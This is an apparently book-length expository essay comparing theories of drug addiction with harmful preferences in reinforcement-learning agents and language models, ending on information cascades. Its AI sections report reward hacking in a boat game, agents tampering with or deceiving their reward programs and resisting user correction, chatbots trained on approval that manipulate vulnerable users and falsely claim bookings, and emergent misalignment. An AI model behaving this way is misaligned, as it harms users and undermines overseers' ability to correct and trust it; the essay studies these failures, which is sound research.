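Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this and found that blocking occurred. Animals that already had one cue for cocaine learned less about a second cue than the model predicted. The simplest conclusion is that a well-predicted dose of cocaine leaves little or no error for most animals to learn from. They may still overrate the drug, but their behaviour fits the version of the example in which the drug's value settles at 3 better than the version in which it keeps climbing.

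This result might hide differences between individuals, since most animals that take drugs never lose control of their intake. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, therefore compared rats that responded strongly to nicotine with the rest. All the rats showed normal blocking with food. With nicotine, most rats showed blocking but the strong responders did not, as Redish had predicted. The strong responders' normal blocking with food rules out the possibility that they were just poor at ignoring redundant cues.

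So Redish's model may be right about a vulnerable minority, but it is wrong as an account of what drugs do to every animal. This is a much narrower claim than the original, and the evidence for it comes from a subgroup of rats given one drug. When Redish wrote the 2021 chapter, nobody knew whether the rats that fail to show blocking are also the ones that will put up with shocks to reach cocaine.

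### Wanting without liking

In 1993, psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a different account of why people pursue drugs they no longer enjoy, the *incentive-sensitisation* theory. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they argue that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward that cues can trigger, but not "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react increasingly strongly to the drug and its cues, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or fades. This sensitivity can last for years.

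The first evidence came from the facial expressions of rats, which lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human infants do. Berridge and colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring region in some rats. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or sought any other reward, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more but didn't make them show more signs of liking it. Apathetic patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still give milkshakes normal ratings.

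People can work for a drug without noticing that they want it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

These findings make it hard to explain addiction as a search for pleasure. Avoiding withdrawal doesn't fully explain it either, because cocaine causes only weak withdrawal and people often relapse months after their symptoms have ended. Robinson and Berridge do accept that avoiding withdrawal motivates many users.

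Redish's model is compatible with much of this. He equates wanting with the value of a situation that the agent could reach, and the prediction error that drives learning is not pleasure either. But in his model the brain responds to each dose in the same way and the prediction errors add up to an inflated value, whereas in incentive sensitisation the response itself gets stronger. Redish acknowledged that his model could include this by letting D grow with experience, so both processes could occur in one person.

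The two explanations are hard to tell apart by watching behaviour. Robinson and Berridge mention flight attendants who smoke but feel little craving on a long flight until it is nearly over. They take this as a sign that context controls wanting, but a learner with a separate value for each situation would behave in much the same way, because at the start of a long flight the next cigarette is hours away. Their claim that stress and excitement can suddenly intensify wanting is harder to explain with a table of stored values.

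Neuroscientists also disagree about whether people with addictions have an overactive or an underactive dopamine system. Brain scans of these people often show fewer dopamine receptors of one type, which some researchers interpret as a deficiency that drives people to take drugs. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy use may have caused the loss. They also argue that a sensitised response may not appear in a scanner because the setting is so different from the places where people take drugs. This argument could explain away almost any negative result, but it has some direct support. Cocaine users who prepared the drug with their usual equipment showed the sensitised response, while a study without the equipment did not find it.

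Sensitisation is also thought to affect only some people, which is consistent with only a minority of users becoming addicted. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates of 25 to 40 per cent for people who try heroin and under 4 per cent for patients prescribed opioids for pain.

### Habits and conflicting values

Habit theories hold that people with addictions keep taking a drug because a situation triggers the action, much as some rats keep pressing a lever for pellets they no longer want. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* presents a study of 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 people with no history of drug or alcohol abuse. Participants learned which actions earned points towards money before researchers made some of the outcomes worthless. The cocaine users kept responding for worthless outcomes more than the others did. Because the actions had nothing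 to do with drugs, the study suggests a general tendency towards habit, but it can't show whether cocaine caused this tendency or whether people who already have it are more likely to become dependent.

Robinson and Berridge object to habit as an explanation of addiction because getting a drug takes ingenuity. A user may have to raise money, find a seller and negotiate a deal, which no fixed routine could fully cover. Redish makes the same point using the example of an addict who robs a convenience store. Habit seems to explain lighting the next cigarette better than it explains finding somewhere to buy cigarettes.

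A failure of value learning may also help explain why someone takes a drug while believing it's a mistake. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) models a brain with several levels of decision-making, from abstract plans down to habits. Each level learns partly from the values of a level above it. In this model, repeated drug use gradually biases the habitual levels towards drug-seeking, even though the drug's value at the abstract level stays low. Such an agent has no single value for the drug that is right or wrong, so correcting its considered opinion would not necessarily change what it does.

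### When the future counts for too little

A person can also come to prefer a drug without any false value. Drugs bring quick rewards and slow harm, and an agent that gives later outcomes little weight may choose them while fully aware of the consequences.

The earlier examples discounted later reward by a fixed fraction for each unit of time. People and other animals do something different. Their valuations fit a *hyperbolic* formula much better:

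V = r/(1 + kd)

Here r is the size of the reward, d is the delay and k sets how steeply the agent discounts. Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone can have either a drink worth 10 on Friday or a clear head worth 20 on the following Monday. Ten days before that Friday, the drink is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the clear head 20/14, or 1.43, so the person plans to stay sober. On Friday evening the drink is worth 10 and the clear head only 20/4, or 5, so the person drinks. The preference switches two days before the drink, although neither option has changed.

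With a fixed discount of 0.9 a day, the clear head would be worth about 1.46 times as much as the drink on every day up to and including Friday. A person with a steeper fixed discount might prefer the drink, but would have preferred it all along. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that the reversals produced by hyperbolic discounting explain many features of addiction. They account well for people who resolve every morning to quit and break the resolution every night.

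People with addictions discount the future unusually steeply, and Redish reports that steep discounting predicts relapse, but this doesn't show whether the discounting or the addiction comes first. In some studies, imagining future events in concrete detail made people discount less and reduced their drug use, which suggests that discounting is part of the cause. But imagining the future might instead reduce drug use by strengthening planning relative to habit.

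The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed in 1988 that people can become addicted even if their preferences never reverse. In their theory of *rational addiction*, people choose whatever gives them the most value over time, and using a drug makes further use more valuable. A user becomes addicted when this positive feedback outweighs the harm the drug does.

A user who discounts the future heavily can have good reason not to quit. Suppose quitting causes 30 units of misery now and makes every later month better by 4 units. For a user who values each month at 0.9 times the month before, the benefits are worth 4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 36 units today, so that user should quit. If another user's rate is 0.8, the same benefits are worth only 16 units, and that user should carry on. Neither user is mistaken about the drug. Whether the second has a harmful preference depends on whether we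 measure welfare by that user's own discounting or give every month of life equal weight.

Redish saw his model as a direct rival to rational addiction theory. Under that theory, users should respond to a drug's price roughly as they respond to other prices, while the agents in his model become less sensitive to price the more they use. Drug use generally falls when prices rise, and both theories can explain this. In animal experiments, most subjects stop taking a drug when the effort or harm involved becomes too great, and only a small proportion continue. Rational addiction might therefore describe many ordinary users better than Redish's model does. It has much more trouble explaining why people repeatedly try to quit and fail, because someone with consistent preferences who judged quitting worthwhile would quit.

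### One symptom, several causes

Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008), in *A unified framework for addiction*, concluded that these theories need not compete, treating addiction as a symptom that could arise from separate vulnerabilities in how an agent makes decisions. A drug may inflate the prediction error or speed up the shift from planning to habit. The agent may discount the future too steeply. It may also plan correctly from a false belief, like a teenager who takes up smoking because he thinks it will make him attractive. Some users take a drug to keep its level in the body steady, which can produce the same behaviour.

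This would explain why each theory has good evidence from some experiments and fails in others. But a framework with room for every theory is hard to refute. It is testable only if researchers can identify which vulnerability a given person has and show that different people need different treatment. Redish himself says that identifying the vulnerability would require specially designed tests, since researchers can't infer the cause from heavy use alone.

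Gambling shows why a single cause is not enough to explain addiction. *Disordered gambling* points out that if addiction required something that adds dopamine directly, only drugs could be addictive. Slot machines do not add dopamine directly, yet people become addicted to them. Overrating their chances is not enough to explain this either, because gamblers ought to learn from their losses.

In 2007, Redish and colleagues proposed a way in which losses might fail to correct a gambler's overestimate of a game's value. Most learning models assume that the agent knows which situation it is in, but a gambler has to decide whether tonight's game is the same kind of situation as last week's. In their model, a win raises the value of the current situation, while a loss can lead the agent to conclude that it was in a different situation. The gambler then attributes the loss to a cold table or a change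 of system, still values a good night as highly as before, and can keep returning to the game. The model fits the observations that problem gamblers often had a big win in the past and that they explain away their losses.

### What rats choose when they have a choice

Most of the evidence that drugs overpower other rewards came from animals that had nothing else to choose. In a common test, a rat must press a lever once for its first dose of cocaine, twice for the second, four times for the third and so on, until it gives up. The eleventh dose takes 1,024 presses. Rats will work harder for cocaine than for saccharin, an artificial sweetener, which makes cocaine look more valuable to them.

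*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments from Serge Ahmed's laboratory in which rats could choose between a lever for intravenous cocaine and a lever for water sweetened with saccharin. Almost all of them preferred the sweet water. Larger doses of cocaine did not change this, and neither did earlier drug use that had sensitised the rats or led them to take more and more. Several rats that had strongly preferred cocaine at first switched to saccharin. The result was the same with sugar water, so it did not depend on the rats mistaking a calorie-free sweetener for food.

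The rats also kept their preference for sweet water when they had to work harder to get it. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), researchers gradually increased the work required for sweet water to as much as 16 times that for cocaine, to find the point at which each rat had no preference. They concluded that most rats value cocaine less than sweet water.

This result is hard to explain with either of the dopamine-based theories. Redish's model predicts that a drug will overtake any fixed alternative after enough doses, but these rats had plenty of experience with cocaine. Incentive sensitisation predicts strong wanting in sensitised animals, but these animals worked harder for something else. Supporters of either theory can appeal to individual differences. Perry, Westenbroek and Becker found in 2013 that a minority of rats choose cocaine over an alternative, and Redish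 identifies them with the rats that will cross an electrified floor to reach it.

Redish thinks the two kinds of test give different results because they engage different ways of deciding. Pressing one lever repeatedly may depend on habit, while choosing between two levers makes the rat compare outcomes. If so, the question of how much a rat values cocaine has no single answer, and an agent can look addicted in one test and sensible in another.

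Social contact can also compete with drugs. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes experiments by Marco Venniro and colleagues in which rats could press one lever for cocaine or a second for access to another rat. Every rat always chose the other rat, unless access came after a long delay or with a punishment. Discounting would predict the effect of delay. According to *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, a 2021 review, rewarding social contact can protect even rats with long experience of cocaine or heroin. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026) traces this competition to dopamine neurons. Rats in that study would also work to switch on the neurons that social contact had activated, so social contact, like drugs, can engage the brain's system for wanting.

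An agent's preference for a drug therefore depends partly on what else it can get. In the worked example, an agent whose best alternative was worth 1 would come to prefer the drug after 4 doses, long before the drug's learned value exceeded its real reward, and that preference would be correct. Replacing that alternative with one worth 5 would change the agent's choice without correcting any of its values. Similarly, people choosing between cocaine and money choose cocaine less often as the sum increases, although Redish's model predicts that larger sums are less effective the longer someone has used the drug.

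A person who takes a drug instead of going to work or seeing friends may lose the job and the friends, and then the drug really is the best option left. A rat in a laboratory choice experiment doesn't face this loss, because both levers will be there tomorrow whatever it chooses today. Other animal studies offer some evidence that drug use and social loss can reinforce each other. The 2021 review reports that isolation and social defeat generally make animals take more drugs later, and that exposure to drugs before birth or in adolescence can disrupt their social behaviour.

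## Harmful preferences in artificial agents

A person who prefers a drug to food and company can lose health, money and friends. It is less obvious what harms a program, because there is no agreed way to measure its welfare. The only available measure is its return, the total reward it collects. But developers decide what earns reward, and a program can collect a lot of it by doing something nobody wanted. This harms the developers or users but not the program, as measured by its return.

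An agent may correctly pursue a badly chosen reward, interfere with the reward signal or the observations it depends on, or learn a tendency in one setting that does damage in others. These three situations are easy to confuse.

### The boat that kept circling

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for moving towards the finish. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean good racing. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

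The boat-racing agent's preference for circling was excellent by the standard of its own return, whereas the agent that followed the anti-expert lost reward by doing so. The boat-racing agent had valued the targets correctly, and more experience would only have made it better at circling. More exploration wouldn't have helped either, since it had already found that circling earned more reward than racing. Researchers call this behavior *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

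### Agents that tamper with their reward

The scoring in CoastRunners worked as its designers wrote it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that interfere with the scoring. Such an agent might alter the program that calculates its reward, or feed that program false information.

Their example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

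R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the reward setting for diamonds, a, should be 1 and the setting for rocks, b, should be −1. The game starts with settings that wrongly reward rocks, and the user corrects them if the agent walks past. The agent can also switch either setting between −1 and 1 by stepping on a particular square. With the correct settings, one diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step, and adding a rock reduces this to 0. With both settings at 1, they earn 2 per step. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will therefore set both to 1 and gather all the diamonds and rocks.

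An agent can also gain reward by feeding its reward program false information. Everitt and colleagues credit Ring and Orseau (2011) with the idea of the *delusion box*, which a highly capable agent builds around itself and its reward program so that it controls everything the program observes. In the grid-world version, the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the agent and the reward program share a camera, this gives some natural protection, because the pictures also block the agent's own view, which it may need to earn reward. If they have separate cameras, the agent can deceive the program and still see where it is going.

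Everitt and colleagues compare tampering with drug use and with a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner, in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains and forgot to eat and sleep. The comparison is imperfect because starvation clearly harms a rat, whatever its reward system registers, while a program that tapes diamonds to its lens only fails at the task its designers had in mind.

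One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward settings, so that it gains nothing by planning to change them. However, an agent that also foresees how a change would affect its later actions will protect its current settings, even if they are wrong. In the grid world, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its settings will never change, it doesn't avoid the user, who corrects the settings, and it then gathers diamonds. These results depend on several assumptions, including that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions.

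### A snake on drugs

None of these agents loses reward under its own reward function. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce one that does. They used the game Snake, in which the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid. Each seed the snake eats makes it one cell longer, and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gave k times as much reward as a seed but lengthened the snake by u cells, which made the rest of the game harder.

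The agent received 20 points for each seed. The board had 8 × 8 cells, the snake began 4 cells long, and the discount factor γ was 0.9. The agent used Q-learning with a table of values, and almost all its moves were random at first.

Behzadan and colleagues count the snake as addicted if it prefers the drug even though eating it leads to a less valuable position. Let V₁ be the value of its position after eating the drug and V₂ the value after eating a seed instead. Then V₁ is lower than V₂, but

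20k + γV₁ > 20 + γV₂

This is the same as 20(k − 1) > γ(V₂ − V₁), so the drug's extra reward must outweigh the discounted loss of later reward. The snake can grow by at most 60 cells before it fills the board, so the researchers put the upper limit on later reward at 60 × 20. A drug that outweighs the loss of all of this will outweigh any smaller loss. Dividing by 20γ gives their condition:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

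Here n is the length of the board's side and L₀ is the snake's starting length, so the right-hand side is 64 − 4 = 60. They also required k/u to be below 1, so the drug gives less reward than seeds for each cell it adds to the snake. A snake that fills the board by eating drugs therefore gets less total reward than one that fills it by eating seeds.

| Run | k | u | (k − 1)/γ (must exceed 60) | k/u (must be below 1) |
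|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug has no effect | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Weak drug | 1.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Strong drug | 6 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.75 |

Behzadan and colleagues state that the strong drug satisfies both conditions, but it misses the first by a factor of more than ten. k would have to exceed 55 to meet the first condition. Since u must be larger than k, a single dose would then stretch the snake over almost the entire board.

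The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for a snake that could fill the whole board with seeds. A snake that usually crashes early has much less to lose, so a drug with k = 6 might still addict it. Because of the mistake, none of the runs tested the condition, so the experiment cannot verify it, although the paper claims it does. The mistake doesn't refute the theory or change what the agents did.

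Behzadan and colleagues repeated training 20 times for each run, for up to 22,000 iterations, and tested the results 100 times. Agents in the run without drug effects scored significantly higher than the others and ate far more seeds than drugs. In both runs with an active drug, the agents settled into mediocre play and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though the difference was not significant. The researchers acknowledge that these agents may have learned a balanced but poor plan, which more exploration could fix.

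That is weak evidence of addiction. The lower scores don't establish a preference for the drug either, because in those two runs even an accidental collision with it lengthened the snake. The drug was also only a larger ordinary reward, unlike the drug in Redish's model, which produces an error that learning can never cancel.

The definition of addiction is also a problem because an agent with perfectly accurate values can meet it whenever a large immediate reward outweighs the disadvantage of a somewhat worse position later. With a discount of 0.9 per move, a seed ten moves away counts for only about a third of its reward, while the stated objective was the undiscounted total. A snake could therefore maximize its discounted reward and still end up with a lower total. This looks more like a person who discounts the future steeply than one whose drug use has inflated the value they place on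 the drug.

### Chatbots that learn whom to mislead

A chatbot rewarded for its users' approval can hack that reward by influencing them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests, on approval from simulated users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards those with the best feedback and away from those with the worst.

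In one setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take heroin, approved if the chatbot encouraged them. In another, the chatbot had to make a booking with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. In others, users were unsure about a risky step, such as skipping a dose of medicine after an organ transplant, or wanted the chatbot to agree with their politics. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, reporting bookings it had never made and endorsing political violence.

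At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only some users, whom they called vulnerable, did so, and gave the chatbot notes on each user's history. Even when just 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to mislead them and treat the rest properly. It gave sensible help to a chef who had been shouting at his staff and his wife when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

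Even a small share of vulnerable users can lead a chatbot to learn harmful behaviour, because targeting them raises its total approval. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and approve only of harmful replies, while the rest approve only of sound ones. A chatbot that always gives sound replies gets approval from 98 per cent of users, and one that always gives harmful replies gets it from 2 per cent. One that can tell the users apart and adapt its replies gets approval from all of them. This is only 2 percentage points more than it would get by always giving sound replies, but no other reward offsets the gain.

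The researchers found it hard to train the behaviour away. Adding conversations from safety datasets did little, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini reject harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a user asked about film-festival tickets but worried about subtitles, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first.

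Standard tests often missed the problem. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the harmful chatbots frequently scored about the same as the original, and the one that targeted 2 per cent of users showed no difference. The added safety data improved some scores without making the therapy chatbot less harmful.

These users were simulated, and the researchers had designed their feedback to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people when less was at stake. We can't infer from the experiment how often commercial chatbots do this, but it does establish that a system can learn through ordinary training to find a vulnerable minority without being instructed to. As in the boat race, the trained system's preference raised its own reward, but here it harmed the people the system talked to.

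### Misconduct that spreads from narrow training

A model can also pick up a bad tendency from examples and apply it in situations it wasn't trained on. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were trained to write computer code with security flaws and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Nature Asia (2026) reports that it appeared in several models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

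The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained version did so over 80 per cent of the time. According to Nature Asia, the retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, the retrained model might say that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity.

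The earlier conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect disappeared when the training examples gave the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as teaching computer security, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the code's apparent purpose as well as how to write it.

Reward hacking, in which an agent simply collects the reward on offer, as in the boat race, can also leave a language model with tendencies that do harm elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became clearly more misaligned when they began to hack their rewards during reinforcement learning, while those that never learned to hack did not. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as those that never had.

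Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. A popular alternative explanation is that the model adopts an evil persona. Before the harmful training, they recorded a model's internal activity on a set of prompts and measured how far each prompt lay from the centre of the training examples. After the training, the model gave more harmful replies to prompts that had been closer. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

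That figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance predicts the answer to any single prompt less well. Other results support their view. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. And when Li and colleagues merely instructed models to play an evil character, the replies showed no such relation to distance. An "evil persona" may describe some of the answers, but it doesn't explain why the model gives them more often to some questions than to others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

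The amount of emergent misalignment depends heavily on how researchers produce and measure it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

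*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models can misbehave at the same rate but in entirely different ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave the misconduct in place but hide it until something in the context triggers it. A low rate of misconduct on a fixed list of questions is therefore weak evidence that a remedy has worked.

### Language models at the slot machine

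Behaviour that looks like addiction can have causes other than a learned harmful preference. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 100 dollars each to play a slot machine. The machine paid three times the bet 30 per cent of the time, so a player lost 10 per cent of each bet on average and the best choice was not to play. Some games fixed every bet at 10 dollars, and others let the model bet any amount from 5 to 100 dollars.

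With fixed bets, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1 per cent of games. When the models could choose their bets, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72 per cent of games, depending on the model. After a loss, models that chose their own bets raised the share of their remaining money at stake by 58 per cent on average. With fixed bets, that share rose by 10 per cent, only because the same 10-dollar bet came out of a smaller balance.

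Lee and colleagues tested whether larger bets could explain the bankruptcies without any change in how the models decided. They gave both groups the same maximum bet and made the fixed group bet that amount every round, so the group with free choice could never bet more. Averaged over three models, the group with free choice still went bankrupt more often, by 7.3 to 45.3 percentage points depending on the maximum.

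A further test with LLaMA-3.1-8B suggests that the risk of bankruptcy rises when the model can change its bet each round. It went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when the bet was fixed at 70 dollars, in 5 per cent when it picked its bet once and kept it, and in 85 per cent when it could pick again each round. Raising the maximum bet to its whole balance made no further difference. But in a repeat of the comparison, the model placed a bet in only 56 of 100 games with fixed stakes, so part of the gap arises because it often didn't play at all.

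In a separate investment game, asking the models to set their own profit goals increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent. Models with a goal often raised it during play.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for behaviour that resembles clinical signs of problem gambling, and they don't claim that the models feel craving. They didn't train the models, and the models learned nothing from one game to the next, so the study cannot show a preference that grew with experience, as it does in a person who starts to gamble. Explicitly instructing the models to maximise expected value also reduced the gap between free and fixed betting in every model that had one, which suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the prompts.

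The models may have learned loss-chasing from human writing. Lee and colleagues showed them an example of a player who kept raising bets, and this increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting style. That result is evidence against direct imitation of an example in the prompt, but it provides little evidence about what the models learned in their original training. All six models are fairly old, so newer ones may play differently.

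### Goals that change as the agent learns

In the cases so far, the reward, the training examples or the prompt explains what the agent does. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues considered how an agent's goals might change through its own learning. They call an actual change in what the agent pursues *motivation drift*. They suggest that, in people, anything that reliably predicts a reward can become rewarding itself. For example, someone who learns that money buys pleasant things may come to pursue money for its own sake.

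An ordinary learned value fades if the reward stops, but in motivation drift the new goal can remain after the old one is gone. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who helps the poor out of faith, then loses the faith and keeps helping. Drift did no harm in that case, but it can also lead a person who hates drugs to take them.

Permanently fixing a machine's goals may not prevent this, because an agent keeps learning what its goals mean, and the same goal can later lead to quite different actions. Herd and colleagues call this *representation drift*. An agent with the goal of making people happy might begin with ordinary kindness and later conclude that it could do better by forcing heroin on them. Herd and colleagues argue that motivation drift gives people some protection, because values that have become goals in their own right can survive a change of belief.

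Copying human motivation would therefore reduce one risk but add another. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that puts its owner in permanent ecstasy without physical harm. Someone who judges the implant by their current goals would refuse it, because it would make them stop caring about those goals, but someone who adds up future pleasure would accept. Everitt and colleagues give their agents the same choice, but Herd and colleagues doubt that it would be practical for a capable agent to predict and judge the results of every plan. The agent would have to rely on stored values for some decisions, as people do, and these could make a new source of pleasure look attractive.

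No experiment supports this argument, and the paper acknowledges that it allows no certain conclusion. Emergent misalignment doesn't confirm it, because in that case the developers changed the model's behaviour by training it on bad examples. A version of Adams and Dickinson's lever test for artificial agents would be more informative, although researchers would still have to distinguish a new goal from a habit.

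### Should engineers borrow from psychiatry?

The Snake experiment was part of a larger proposal by Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, to treat harmful behaviour in machines as a mental disorder. They argue that advanced systems may become too complex for anyone to analyse completely, and that psychiatrists already work with such a system, the human mind. Engineers could catalogue machine disorders, diagnose them from unusual behaviour, and treat them by retraining the agent or adjusting its reward signal, so they would not need to erase the agent and lose everything useful it had learned.

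Borrowed concepts can suggest good experiments. Lee and colleagues took loss-chasing from clinical research, measured it in models, and found that the models did worse when they could change their bets. Clinical research has also borrowed ideas from machine learning, as in Redish's model of addiction.

A psychiatric label becomes a problem when it is used to explain an agent's behavior. Psychiatrists commonly look for deviance from a norm, distress, dysfunction and danger. A new kind of agent has no healthy population to deviate from, and nobody knows how to test a program for distress. The boat showed no dysfunction in learning. Calling its circling compulsive would direct attention to the agent when the fault was in the reward.

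The chatbot that misled 2 per cent of its users would also have been hard to diagnose from unusual behaviour, because it behaved normally with everyone else. Retraining it on safe conversations improved its test scores more than its actual behaviour.

Engineers can run identical copies of a program, change one reward, training example or note, and compare what happens, as the MIT researchers did with Agent 7. No psychiatrist can do this with a patient. Where such a test is possible, it gives better evidence of the cause than any list of symptoms. The analogy with psychiatry is more useful when engineers can't run one, as with a system that outsiders can only question and observe.

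## How errors spread among animals and people

A driver who follows the cars in front can see which way they turn but not why. Following them is often good enough. Laland (2004) describes a common assumption among biologists that learning from others is inherently useful because it saves an animal from searching its whole range, tasting every possible food and finding out for itself which predators are dangerous.

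Copying can pay for the copier without helping the group. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), and a version with invented numbers gives the idea. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1 to an animal and working it out alone costs 0.2, which leaves 0.8. A copier pays nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the world has changed since then and made every old behaviour wrong. If a share x of the population copies, a copier is right with probability R, where

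R = 0.9[(1 − x) + xR]

The first copier imitates an animal that learned alone and gets 0.9, so copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly imitate other copiers, and some of the behaviour they copy has been out of date for generations. Once five in nine animals are copiers, R has fallen to 0.8 and copying no longer has an advantage. The average animal then does exactly as well as it would if none had ever copied.

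This applies to animals that copy blindly. An animal can do better if it copies first and works things out alone only when the copied behaviour fails. But it has to notice the failure, and the agent that followed the anti-expert through repeated penalties had never learned to do that.

### How a cascade starts

In Rogers's model, copying fails because the world changes. Copying can also make an error persist in a group when nothing changes and everyone reasons correctly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone initially thinks restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better. Then 99 people get a private tip favouring B, and one gets an equally reliable tip favouring A.

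If the person with the tip for A chooses first, all 100 can end up at A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. This cancels their own tip for B, so they follow their slight initial preference and go to A. They would have gone there whichever tip they had, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and faces the same decision.

This is an *information cascade*, a run of choices in which each agent copies its predecessors and ignores its own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often cascades go wrong. In their basic model, people choose in turn between two options that at first look equally good. Each person gets a private signal about which is better and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. Suppose each signal is right two times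 in three. The first person follows their signal. If the second person's signal conflicts with the first person's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced, so the second person tosses a coin.

| First signal | Second signal | Probability | What the two people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4/9 | Both choose the better option |
| Right | Wrong | 2/9 | Half the time both choose the better option, half the time they differ |
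| Wrong | Right | 2/9 | Half the time both choose the worse option, half the time they differ |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1/9 | Both choose the worse option |

The first two people both choose the better option with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, and both choose the worse one with probability 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. They choose differently in the remaining 2/9 of cases.

If the first two people choose the same option, the third should copy them whatever their own signal is. Two matching choices are right 5 times for every 2 times they are wrong. A contrary signal halves those odds to 5 to 4, which still favours copying. Because the third person should copy either way, their choice reveals nothing about their signal. The fourth person and everyone after them therefore face the same odds of 5 to 2, so the fiftieth person, who sees 49 others agree, has no more evidence than the third had.

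If the first two differ, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. So the probability W that a group ends in a wrong cascade satisfies

W = 2/9 + (2/9)W

which gives W = 2/7. Cascades also start quickly. After ten people, only about 1 group in 1,800 is still without one.

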